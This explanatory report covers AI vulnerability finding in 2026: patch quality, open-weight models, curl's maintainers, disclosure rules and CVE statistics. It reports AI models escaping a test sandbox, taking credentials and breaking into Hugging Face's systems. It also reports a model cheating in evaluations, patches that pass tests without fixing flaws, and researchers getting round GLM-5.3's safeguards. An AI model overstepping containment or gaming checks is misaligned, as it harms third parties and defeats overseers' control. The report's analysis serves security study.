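In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six recent vulnerabilities, chosen for being serious and complicated. They varied the instructions, the tools and how accurately they described the problem. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. The researchers had expected a failure rate above 30%, and the results were worse. The models often fixed only some of the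 vulnerable paths, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

Six hard cases are weak evidence about 948 mostly unknown ones, and OpenAI used a different model and had people review the results. But the finding shows why that human review is necessary. Even human-written fixes sometimes fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a figure of 7% for older security fixes that left the flaw partly open. At that rate, about 66 of OpenAI's 948 patches would need a second attempt.

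OpenAI acknowledged this problem in June. Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every finding by hand before a maintainer saw it, because the models still produced "a high volume of false positives". They also removed duplicates, corrected severity ratings and rewrote patches to suit each project. By then they had identified hundreds of issues and merged dozens of patches across 19 projects.

### Browsers, other operating systems and logic flaws

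The same June announcement gave results for other important software:

- over ten exploitable vulnerabilities in Apple's Safari browser, from about a week of concentrated work;
- five in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs JavaScript, three of which developers fixed within days of introducing them;
- a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an ordinary user take full control;
- 34 confirmed vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, with seven privilege escalation exploits.

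The V8 result is closest to what Schneier hoped for in 2021, when he predicted that developers would eventually run such tools on new code before attackers could use it. A search can in principle clear the backlog of old flaws in OpenBSD, while catching flaws within days of their introduction stops a new backlog from forming.

A Firefox case offers some evidence on the older question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. OpenAI found a flaw in the browser during a safety evaluation, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. According to OpenAI, the patch led five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit at the event. If the patch was the reason, as many as five teams were relying on the same flaw, which is far more overlap than RAND's data from before 2017 suggested. Their withdrawal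 would also suggest that good Firefox exploits were scarce enough for one repair to matter. This was only one contest, though, and teams that choose the same target in the same season may well look in the same places.

Logic flaws don't cause a crash that a tool can detect, so finding them takes other methods. Trail of Bits used one called differential testing, which compares how two programs that follow the same standard respond to the same input. The responses should match, so a difference may mean that one program is wrong. The method is old, but it requires special code to connect each program to a common test, and writing that code used to take weeks or months. OpenAI's coding agent wrote it within days. The team also tested programs against their published specifications. Both methods give an agent something to check suspected flaws against, though many private websites have neither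 a comparable program nor a written specification.

### GLM-5.3 and the open-weight delay

The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. It reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says 1,097 were of medium to high severity. TechSpot (2026) later described more than 1,000 as "critical", a higher severity than the company's own figures support.

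Anthropic tested the claim about exploits, which had been its main worry about Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, that is about 49 successes against 57. If each attempt was also independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 40% of the time. Abdullahi (2026) was therefore cautious in writing "nears" in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

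Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and a dangerous unrestricted model makes Anthropic's argument for restricting models look stronger. But the result was also awkward for Anthropic, because Mythos Preview's most distinctive ability had stayed distinctive for about five months. On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had no model to sell, had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The model's scores may still overstate its ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that in tests by the company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed attacks with several stages but broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

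Most estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones at this kind of work. The estimates differ partly because they use different dates. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it delayed releasing the weights, and CAISI's assessment of the open-weight model came more than five months after Anthropic's announcement. The gap would be longer still if counted from when Anthropic first had Mythos Preview running internally.

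The choice of test matters more. On CyberGym, a benchmark of previously described flaws, GLM-5.3 reportedly beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean no delay. It did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Lbath and colleagues compared the dates on which each type of model first did a task unattended. They found that open-weight models followed closed ones within months at discovering and validating flaws, but did not report the same for patching. These dates mark first successes, which tend to come before reliable performance.

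CAISI and Britain's AISI had jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July. The results, reported by Woodward and Rogoyski, show how much the measures can differ for one model.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the V8 engine, 41 recent flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
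| Completed the whole attack | 1 attempt in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The network exercise appears to be the one AISI used in April, when Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Kimi K3 was therefore about level with Opus 4.6, which was on sale by the end of March, so the delay on this exercise was at least four months. Kimi K3 wasn't close to the leaders on exploits for V8, so whether open-weight models posed a threat depended on whether the target was a badly run office network or a browser.

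The comparison also understates how useful open-weight models are to criminals. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but a criminal who pays for a closed model gets it with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Zhipu had taken more precautions. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed Zhipu was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly cite safety as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights. The company said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. But Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's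 protected models. Zhipu can also run its screening and monitoring software only on its own servers, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

### A reporter with no coding experience

A novice may have access to a model without being able to use it. The best-documented attempt came from Greg Otto, a CyberScoop journalist who covers security but cannot program. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding, testing and reporting a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on that lets administrators of WordPress websites manage files and edit code. More than 40,000 sites had installed it. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

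Otto first asked Google's Gemini what sort of program would suit a beginner. Gemini suggested add-ons that were popular and well maintained but complicated enough to hide a mistake. He followed its directions without at first understanding the terms. The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making a change the administrator did not intend. Flaws of this type are common, and Otto did not expect his to become well known.

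Otto's experiment is stronger evidence about novices than the exploit Anthropic engineers got working overnight in April, because those engineers could program and were using a restricted model. He still knew things that most novices don't, such as what a vulnerability is worth and where to report one. A reporter who spent six hours and found nothing would also probably not have published an article, so his success doesn't show how often others fail. Otto concluded only that the barrier to discovery had disappeared for "many classes of bugs". That seems fair for common mistakes in small web programs, but it would not extend to the kernel exploits above, for which OpenAI needed an unreleased model and over a million dollars.

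### Turning fixes into exploits

When developers fix a flaw in open-source software, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong, so an attacker who wants an n-day does not have to search for one. In 2024 the Illinois researchers' GPT-4 agent exploited mostly simple n-days using written descriptions of them.

By 2026 the targets were much harder. The 41 V8 flaws in the official test of Kimi K3 were all already known and came from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark. The strongest closed models took full control in about half of them. According to Lbath and colleagues, AI laboratories now warn that exploits could appear within hours of a fix.

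This makes large repair campaigns riskier than they look. Once each of the 948 kernel patches is public, attackers can use it to locate a flaw that OpenAI has already shown to be exploitable. Machines that update themselves within a day benefit, but a machine that its owner updates twice a year may be worse off for months, because flaws that were hard to find become easy to find. However, the labs' warning is about what models could do, and attackers still need a reason to go to this trouble when older weaknesses work.

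### Who should have access

By the summer the two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, offered their models' strongest hacking abilities only to people they had vetted. Anthropic released its next models as a pair, Claude Fable 5 for general customers and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. OpenAI ran a vetting scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Access extended beyond governments and giant companies, since 1Password's three researchers had used approved versions of both companies' models for their patching experiment.

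In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are at a university in Britain, one of the affected countries, write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners.

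Anthropic's case for restriction, as Fasano and colleagues argue it, is that withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start before malicious actors had a similar model. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September came 163 days after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. By then, any flaw reported before 19 June would have reached the end of a 90-day disclosure period, so the software's developers had a reasonable chance to write a fix. Getting the fix onto machines takes longer. If a patch appears at the end of the 90 days and then needs six months to reach 90% of a large organisation's computers, the process lasts about nine months, which is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind.

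A five-month delay therefore does a lot to protect a browser, whose makers can write a fix quickly and send it out automatically, and very little to protect a hospital device that nobody updates. The delay matters most against criminals who must wait for a model they can download. A state that has its own laboratories or can steal a model may not have to wait.

Opponents of restriction argue that it mainly excludes defenders. Jeremy Howard raised this concern about GPT-2 in 2019, but by 2026 there was better evidence for it. The June order applied to allied governments and had no effect on Chinese models, so a British company could lose access to Anthropic's models, while a few weeks later Kimi K3 was freely available both to that company and to anyone who wanted to attack it. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit defenders.

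Woodward and Rogoyski think few countries can afford to train leading models themselves. They recommend that the rest negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as insurance, though they warn that this insurance is "more politically exposed" than people commonly assume. They also admit that losing access is more a future problem than a present one, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings, such as missing updates, that an organisation can correct without an advanced model.

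Their concession weakens the case both for and against restriction in the short term. If most attackers don't need new exploits, keeping exploit-writing models from them does little to prevent attacks. The strongest argument for a delay is that it would hold back the rarer attackers who do need new exploits, but this argument depends on defenders using the time. According to Anthropic, developers had fixed only a small share of the serious flaws it had reported by May, which suggests that many had not been able to use the time.

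Choosing who may use a model is also different from choosing what it may do. A general model with good safeguards can help a small company check its own code and refuse to attack someone else's, but it often can't tell the two jobs apart because both begin with finding the same flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore relied on vetting people for the most sensitive work, which drew complaints from those left out.

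### Break-ins during tests

In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped from a test. The company had reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment it believed was isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, identified a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. In August Meta said that one of its models had also hacked another company. Anthropic and Google confirmed similar incidents.

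These were real intrusions, so nobody could dismiss them as results from a benchmark with planted flaws. They showed that a model could find and use a zero-day while pursuing another goal, without anyone asking it to attack that system. They were weaker evidence of how models would do against an alert defender.

Many news reports said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski think this shifts blame away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complicated paths through a computer system, and nobody had enforced a boundary. Anthropic was more critical of its own models. In September it judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Both accounts may be right, since the damage would have been prevented by either a better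 boundary or a model careful enough to stop at a poor one.

Vetting customers and limiting exports would not have covered these incidents, because those measures apply to people outside the laboratory. The developers themselves were running the models, with fewer safeguards than any customer would get. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that regulators have focused too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies contain the models they use internally.

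## How open-source maintainers experienced AI bug reports

Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, have to deal with reports of flaws in their software, whether those come from OpenAI's agents or a novice with a free chatbot. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, has described this in unusual detail. curl's library has an estimated 30 billion installations, and seven people handle the project's security reports. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) complained that AI-written reports of imaginary flaws were wearing the team out. When he wrote *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) nine months later, the team was getting twice as many reports, and most were good.

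### Imaginary flaws

curl's team first decides whether a report describes a vulnerability at all. If the risk is negligible, they treat the problem as "just a bug", as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Before AI, he estimated in a talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site, about one report in six turned out to be a real vulnerability.

In May 2025 someone sent curl a supposed exploit for its handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a proof of concept and debugger output. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. That month Stenberg announced that he would instantly ban anyone who sent such reports. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reposted, he wrote that curl had not yet seen "a single valid security report done with AI help".

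By early July, about 20% of the year's reports were obvious AI slop and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Without the obvious slop, the genuine share would still have been only about 6%, so it cannot explain the whole decline. Stenberg suspected that AI had also written many of the other bad reports.

Three or four members of the curl team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Only one report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours per genuine vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

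Stenberg considered charging a fee to submit a report, but thought this too hostile for an open project. HackerOne, the website that received curl's reports, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad ones, but they could open new accounts. The remaining option was to stop paying rewards. Since 2019 curl had paid over $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, and Stenberg had considered the reward program a success, but at the end of January 2026 he announced that it had ended.

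### Why the reports improved

curl moved its security reports to GitHub in February and back to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. From then on the reports were different. By October, Stenberg, in *"ignore the slop"*, could write that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months.

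| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Less than half the 2025 rate | About one in six |
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One batch from Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 in one email | 5 (11%) |

Ending the rewards probably stopped many of the worst reports. Submissions fell sharply in February, though Stenberg thought the move to GitHub might also have discouraged people. But ending the rewards cannot explain why so many more people sent reports from March onward, or why more of those reports were correct.

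Better models are a more likely reason for the trend than changes to rewards. Stenberg asked other open-source developers whether they were seeing the same trend, and people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. The poll was informal, but those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards at the same time.

The reporter's skill mattered a lot in 2025. In one week that September, according to Stenberg's weekly email, curl received slop whose test code did not even use curl, as well as several very accurate reports, mostly from one researcher, Joshua Rogers. But a few experts are unlikely to explain the flood of reports in 2026, because most people who report flaws to curl have never done so before.

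Models also made it easier to prove that a flaw is real. A good report includes a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Writing one used to be a complicated part of the reporter's job, but Stenberg says it is now "just a prompt or two". A reproducer is useful only if the maintainers run it, because the fake report of May 2025 also came with a proof of concept. Lbath and colleagues found two reward schemes that now require proof with each report, but they found no measurement of whether the rule helps.

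Models are still poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. In October curl joined OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects on request. On 5 November the team received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five (11%), all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the share confirmed. Even so, 80% of the batch were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year.

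### wolfSSL's 97%

Lbath and colleagues compare curl's 5% with a 97% confirmation rate at wolfSSL, an encryption library from the company that supports Stenberg's full-time work on curl. Much of the gap may come from what each figure covers. The 5% covers reports that strangers sent in 2025 in the hope of a reward, and it excludes ordinary bugs. The 97% dates from October 2026, when models were far better. If curl had counted every real problem in Anthropic's November batch, its rate for that batch would have been 41 out of 45, or 91%.

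wolfSSL's developers also thought much more highly of Claude Mythos Preview than Stenberg did. In *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL*, wolfSSL wrote that it already spent thousands of dollars a month testing its code with other models, and that none of them had found what Mythos Preview did. The findings led to eight CVE records and a new release. One critical flaw on Anthropic's public list let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. Of the four claims from the curl scan that Stenberg's team had rejected, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was just a bug.

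Both projects had used AI scanners before, so earlier scanning does not fully explain the difference. Code size may matter more, since wolfSSL has about 2 million lines, roughly eleven times as many as curl, and so more places where a flaw could occur. wolfSSL is also a business with paid developers, and says it fixes a reported flaw in 36 hours on average. Most of curl's security team do the work in their spare time.

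### Why good reports take longer to deal with

A false report takes the team a few hours, but a correct one takes longer. The maintainers check that nobody has already reported the flaw, reproduce it and judge its severity. Then they write a fix and a test. Some of the patches in Anthropic's November batch were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix. The team must also find out which past versions contain the flaw and publish an advisory. Users then wait for the next release to get the fix, and curl normally has one every eight weeks.

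Even rejecting a report can take months. When the curl project refused a CVE record for a bug involving website names that begin with a dot, the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked the project for the same explanation three times in four months before agreeing with its decision.

After maintainers release a fix, users still have to install it. IT staff at a large US power company asked Stenberg to update a vulnerable copy of curl's library on a Windows machine. He had to refuse because another company's application had installed it, and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it.

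By May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). If each report still took 1.5 to 12 hours to assess, the team had 10 to 84 hours of work a week before fixing anything. Stenberg wrote that his wife had, for the first time, said she was concerned about his hours.

In July curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and work on features again. Companies that paid for support kept it during the pause, but no new ones signed up, so he concluded that commercial users were not worried. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause.

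Some people hope that such a flood will end once AI has found all the old bugs. In April Stenberg argued that if the tools were close to that point, new reports would mostly concern recently written code, so the average age of curl's reported vulnerabilities would fall. Neither the average nor the median age had begun to fall. He warned that one project is weak evidence and that every fix can introduce a new bug. He also predicted that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November the team had confirmed 81, as many as the reward scheme had produced in six years.

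### Who gets their reports fixed

Anthropic's own records show the imbalance more clearly. Coopersmith (2026) copied the totals to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
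| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic had a backlog too. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of its findings, but it had reported only about 1,870 of those to maintainers, partly because it lacked the capacity to report more.

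Lbath and colleagues compared how often developers fixed the bugs that different programmes reported. The first three programmes below did not use language models.

| Programme | How the reports reached developers | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected by Google's researchers | 376 | 351 (93%) |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 (71%) |
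| syzbot, 2019 to 2023, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 (26%) |
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Selected by Google's researchers | 87 | 82 (94%) |
| Anthropic, to November 2026 | In bulk, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 (25%) |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | In bulk, after review by engineers | 2,118 | 506 (24%) |
| Anthropic, to November 2026 | In bulk, without outside review | 3,216 | 165 (5%) |

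The programmes differ in much more than how they deliver reports, as OSS-Fuzz and syzbot did before AI, so these figures don't establish that developers are more likely to fix a carefully selected bug than one reported with a thousand others. Google's researchers mostly look for serious flaws in important software, and the developers of that software have good reason to fix those first. Some figures count fixes made within 90 days of a report, while others include reports that were only days old. Anthropic sent more than two-thirds of its reports after 22 May, so many developers had not had long to respond.

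The two Anthropic rows are the fairest comparison because Anthropic found all the flaws in both with its own models. Developers fixed reviewed reports five times as often as unreviewed ones. But the outside firms that reviewed the reports prioritized serious flaws and removed false reports, which contain nothing to fix. Some of the gap therefore comes from which reports Anthropic chose to have reviewed, and the table doesn't show how much.

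Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits, suggests that careful review is not enough to get flaws fixed. Maintainers apply to join, and an engineer spends a week on each selected project. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) criticised people who "file an issue, flex, and walk away", and reported 37 merged patches, including bug fixes and new tests and features that maintainers had been meaning to add. Yet by November developers had fixed only 24% of the flaws the programme reported.

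Finished patches may have been in short supply. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers accepted 69% of the patches the programme submitted. If all 506 fixes came from those accepted patches, Trail of Bits had submitted about 730, and roughly two-thirds of the reported flaws had no patch waiting. In that case, paying engineers to write and test patches would help more than paying for further searches.

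### How long to keep a flaw secret

The usual 90 days of secrecy make less sense when many people run similar models on the same code and may find the same flaw. By April 2026, curl was getting detailed duplicate reports.

The most serious collision came that autumn in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. On 21 October, Sabin (2026) reported in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that researchers, partly with the help of an OpenAI model, had found two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Both had existed for decades. Officials in countries including the US and Japan told website owners to install the fix or consider going offline, and the forum 4chan and some Wikipedia services shut down until they could install it. Three parties had reported the same flaw within six weeks, and attackers had tried to exploit it before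 the agreed secrecy period ended.

A simple model shows what such a collision would mean for a 90-day wait. If other finders turn up at random, at an average rate of r a week, the chance that at least one does so within t weeks is

1 − e^(−rt).

In the PHP case, two more reports followed the first within six weeks, about one every three weeks. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw is 28% after one week, 74% after four and almost 99% after 90 days. RAND's figure for 90 days, from before AI, was 0.87%. The PHP flaw is well known partly because more than one person found it, so the rate for ordinary flaws must be far lower, though nobody has measured it recently.

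Some maintainers have changed their rules for reporting bugs. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux kernel developers now ask people to treat any bug found with AI as already public, presumably because somebody else's model could find it too. Since 26 October, people who find a low- or medium-severity flaw in curl must report it in public, while high and critical ones stay private. More than 90% of curl's recent reports were below high severity.

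Stenberg chose public reports because the team was overloaded. He accepted that they would take just as much work, but hoped that more people would share it. Outsiders can help judge a report and look for related mistakes before a release. Previously, what he called an army of researchers would run each new fix through their models after the release to see what it had missed. Companies that distribute curl can also prepare their updates sooner.

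The argument for shorter secrecy is strongest when attackers probably know about a flaw already, because then secrecy mainly keeps defenders from helping. If they don't know, publishing early helps them find it. Stenberg acknowledged that the new policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. They can read curl's reports at once, but the project sends full details to the CVE database only when it releases the fix, perhaps several weeks later. Many companies' security scanners rely on that database, so an attacker who follows the project could know about a flaw well before an ordinary user.

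Linux's rule is riskier in this respect because it makes no exception for severe flaws. Read literally, it would cover all 948 exploitable kernel flaws that OpenAI announced in November. A shorter deadline also gives developers less time to test a patch, and a rushed patch may fix only part of the flaw.

curl's most serious flaw of the year shows that secrecy can be much shorter than 90 days without disappearing. An Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported it on 15 September, and curl confirmed it within hours. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The team brought its next release forward by two weeks, warned Linux distributors and paying customers in advance, and published the details with the fix on 14 October, after 29 days.

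The PHP case supports both sides. Secrecy did not keep the flaw from attackers, but it lasted long enough for developers to have a patch ready when governments warned about it. If the first finder had published at once, millions of website owners could only have taken their sites offline or hoped that nobody attacked them.

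## What vulnerability and attack records show

The experiences of curl and PHP may not be typical, so Lbath and colleagues looked for wider effects in about a decade of public records. They first collected 503 statements by AI laboratories, security vendors, maintainers, government agencies and academics about the consequences of AI bug finding, and identified seven common expectations. Some of these came true in 2026. The number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled, and more of them were severe. But developers took about as long as before to fix a reported flaw, and the first known attacks came no sooner by the study's measure.

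### What each source covers

| Source | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list, 304,028 records published since 2018 | Number of disclosed flaws, their severity and finders | Flaws that nobody has published yet, and usually the finder's tools |
| Dated software releases | Time from the release that introduced a flaw to its fix | Most software, since the age is known for most Linux kernel records but only 2–3% of others |
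| 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative | Time from report to fix | Reports that vendors never fixed, and AI finds, since none of these advisories credits an AI system |
| Chrome's bug tracker | Time from report to fix | All other software |
| Catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Time from CVE record to listed attack | Undetected attacks, and further attacks on a flaw already listed |
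| Public collections of exploit code | Time from CVE record to first public exploit | Exploits that attackers keep to themselves |

Vulnerability and attack records lag behind events. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of the data company VulnCheck found that only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic announced in May had led to CVE records. Some of the findings were false or trivial, but many real ones had clearly not reached the public list yet. The number of CVE records could therefore keep rising for months even if everyone stopped searching.

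### Twice as many vulnerabilities

Organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), by mid-year forecasters at FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected roughly 66,000 records for the whole year, because the volume was running 46% above their original forecast. The actual total had passed that figure by the end of October.

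FIRST's forecasters attributed the rise in records partly to changes in how organisations report flaws, so more records don't always mean more discoveries. Six of the bodies that issue CVE numbers, including GitHub, Microsoft and VulnCheck itself, accounted for two-thirds of the increase, and VulnCheck had deliberately expanded the number it issues. The size of the increase also depends on who is counting. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 21,667 disclosures in the first half of 2026, an increase of 8%, while Garrity found that CVE records grew by 45% over the previous six months.

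Still, changes at a few organisations can't explain the whole rise, because it affected every type of vulnerability and about two-thirds of the largest issuers. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after never growing more than 1.3-fold in a year since 2019. Records from third parties, such as researchers and reward programmes, rose only 1.6-fold, although they had been growing faster than vendors' records since 2022. Vendors had always had access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues concluded that code owners had probably gained the most from AI bug finding so far. That is plausible, but some vendors may also have begun publishing records for flaws they used to fix quietly.

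### How much of the increase is due to AI?

In 2025, 268 records named an AI system as the finder. Between January and October 2026, 2,290 did, but they still made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of each quarter's records. Most records don't mention any tool, and 57% of those from 2026 don't name a finder. Lbath and colleagues could recognise an AI discovery only if the credit named the system or its operator, or a laboratory or vendor had published a list. Their count therefore leaves out bugs that researchers found with a chatbot but reported under their own names.

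The named discoveries rose by about 2,000 while all records rose by about 50,000, so AI accounts for at least 4% of the increase, but the records don't give a useful upper limit.

The percentage also stayed nearly constant while the total grew rapidly. AI could have caused most of the increase, with a small, steady fraction of its users saying they used it, or better reporting could have raised both the total and the number of discoveries credited to AI. The timing fits the arrival of stronger models, but nobody can calculate AI's share from these records.

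### Severity, age and new finders

The share of scored records rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. To check whether this came from a change in who was publishing, Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuers fixed at that of 2025. With that adjustment, the share rose four points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, and then eleven points to 57% in the latest period.

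Records that name an AI system were no more severe than other records from the same issuers, so the jump can't be attributed to them. Severity scores are also judgments. Lbath and colleagues used the issuer's own score where there was one and otherwise a score from CISA or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* reports that in April NIST restricted the records it would add details to, which leaves more of the scoring to issuers. Scores may be too high if issuers accept the ratings that AI tools suggest, since Anthropic's assessors had to lower nearly a third of its model's serious ratings.

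Old bugs are better evidence that the search itself improved, because fuzzers and human reviewers had missed them for a decade or more. Between July and October 2026, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared at 6 to 11 times the previous year's monthly rate across the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Most of this increase followed the overall rise in records, but the share of old bugs among dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points.

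From January to October 2026, CVE records credited 10,326 different finders of vulnerabilities, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People or groups with no earlier credit since 2018 received 70% of the credits. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it reached 51%.

This is the broadest evidence so far for the claim that people without the relevant skill would be able to find vulnerabilities, which otherwise rests on cases like the CyberScoop reporter's. But the records name finders without giving their qualifications, so a first-time finder may be an expert. A professional who used to report flaws without credit, a new company, and an experienced researcher using a new pseudonym would all count as first-time finders.

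### Why the time to fix looks unchanged

The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but the data for that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

The median time to fix includes only the flaws that vendors fixed, so it can hold steady while they fall behind on their reports. Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports one year and fixes them all in a median of 110 days. The next year it receives 300 and fixes only 100, at the same speed. The median is still 110 days, but 200 flaws remain. Something similar is happening to outside maintainers, who have left unfixed most of the flaws reported to them in bulk. A set deadline also gives vendors a reason to finish just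 before it, whatever their workload.

Chrome's developers did get faster. They fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. They took only 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system. Those reports may have included better proof or described more urgent flaws. Either way, Google has far more people to do this work than curl, whose security team has seven members.

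### Do attacks now come before the patch?

For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time to listing was between 2 and 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of listings came on or before the day of the record. Neither measure showed a trend. Public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026 than in the previous six years, at a median of 5 days compared with 1 or 2.

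Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, seems to have found the opposite. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimated that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was −7 days, so attacks began on average a week before the patch. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives Mandiant's earlier figures as 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 for 2021 and 2022. The mean then fell to 5 days in 2023 and −1 in 2024.

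VulnCheck uses a third measure, the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using on or before the day the CVE record was published. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reported that this share rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025. The share fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

| Measure | Starting point | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
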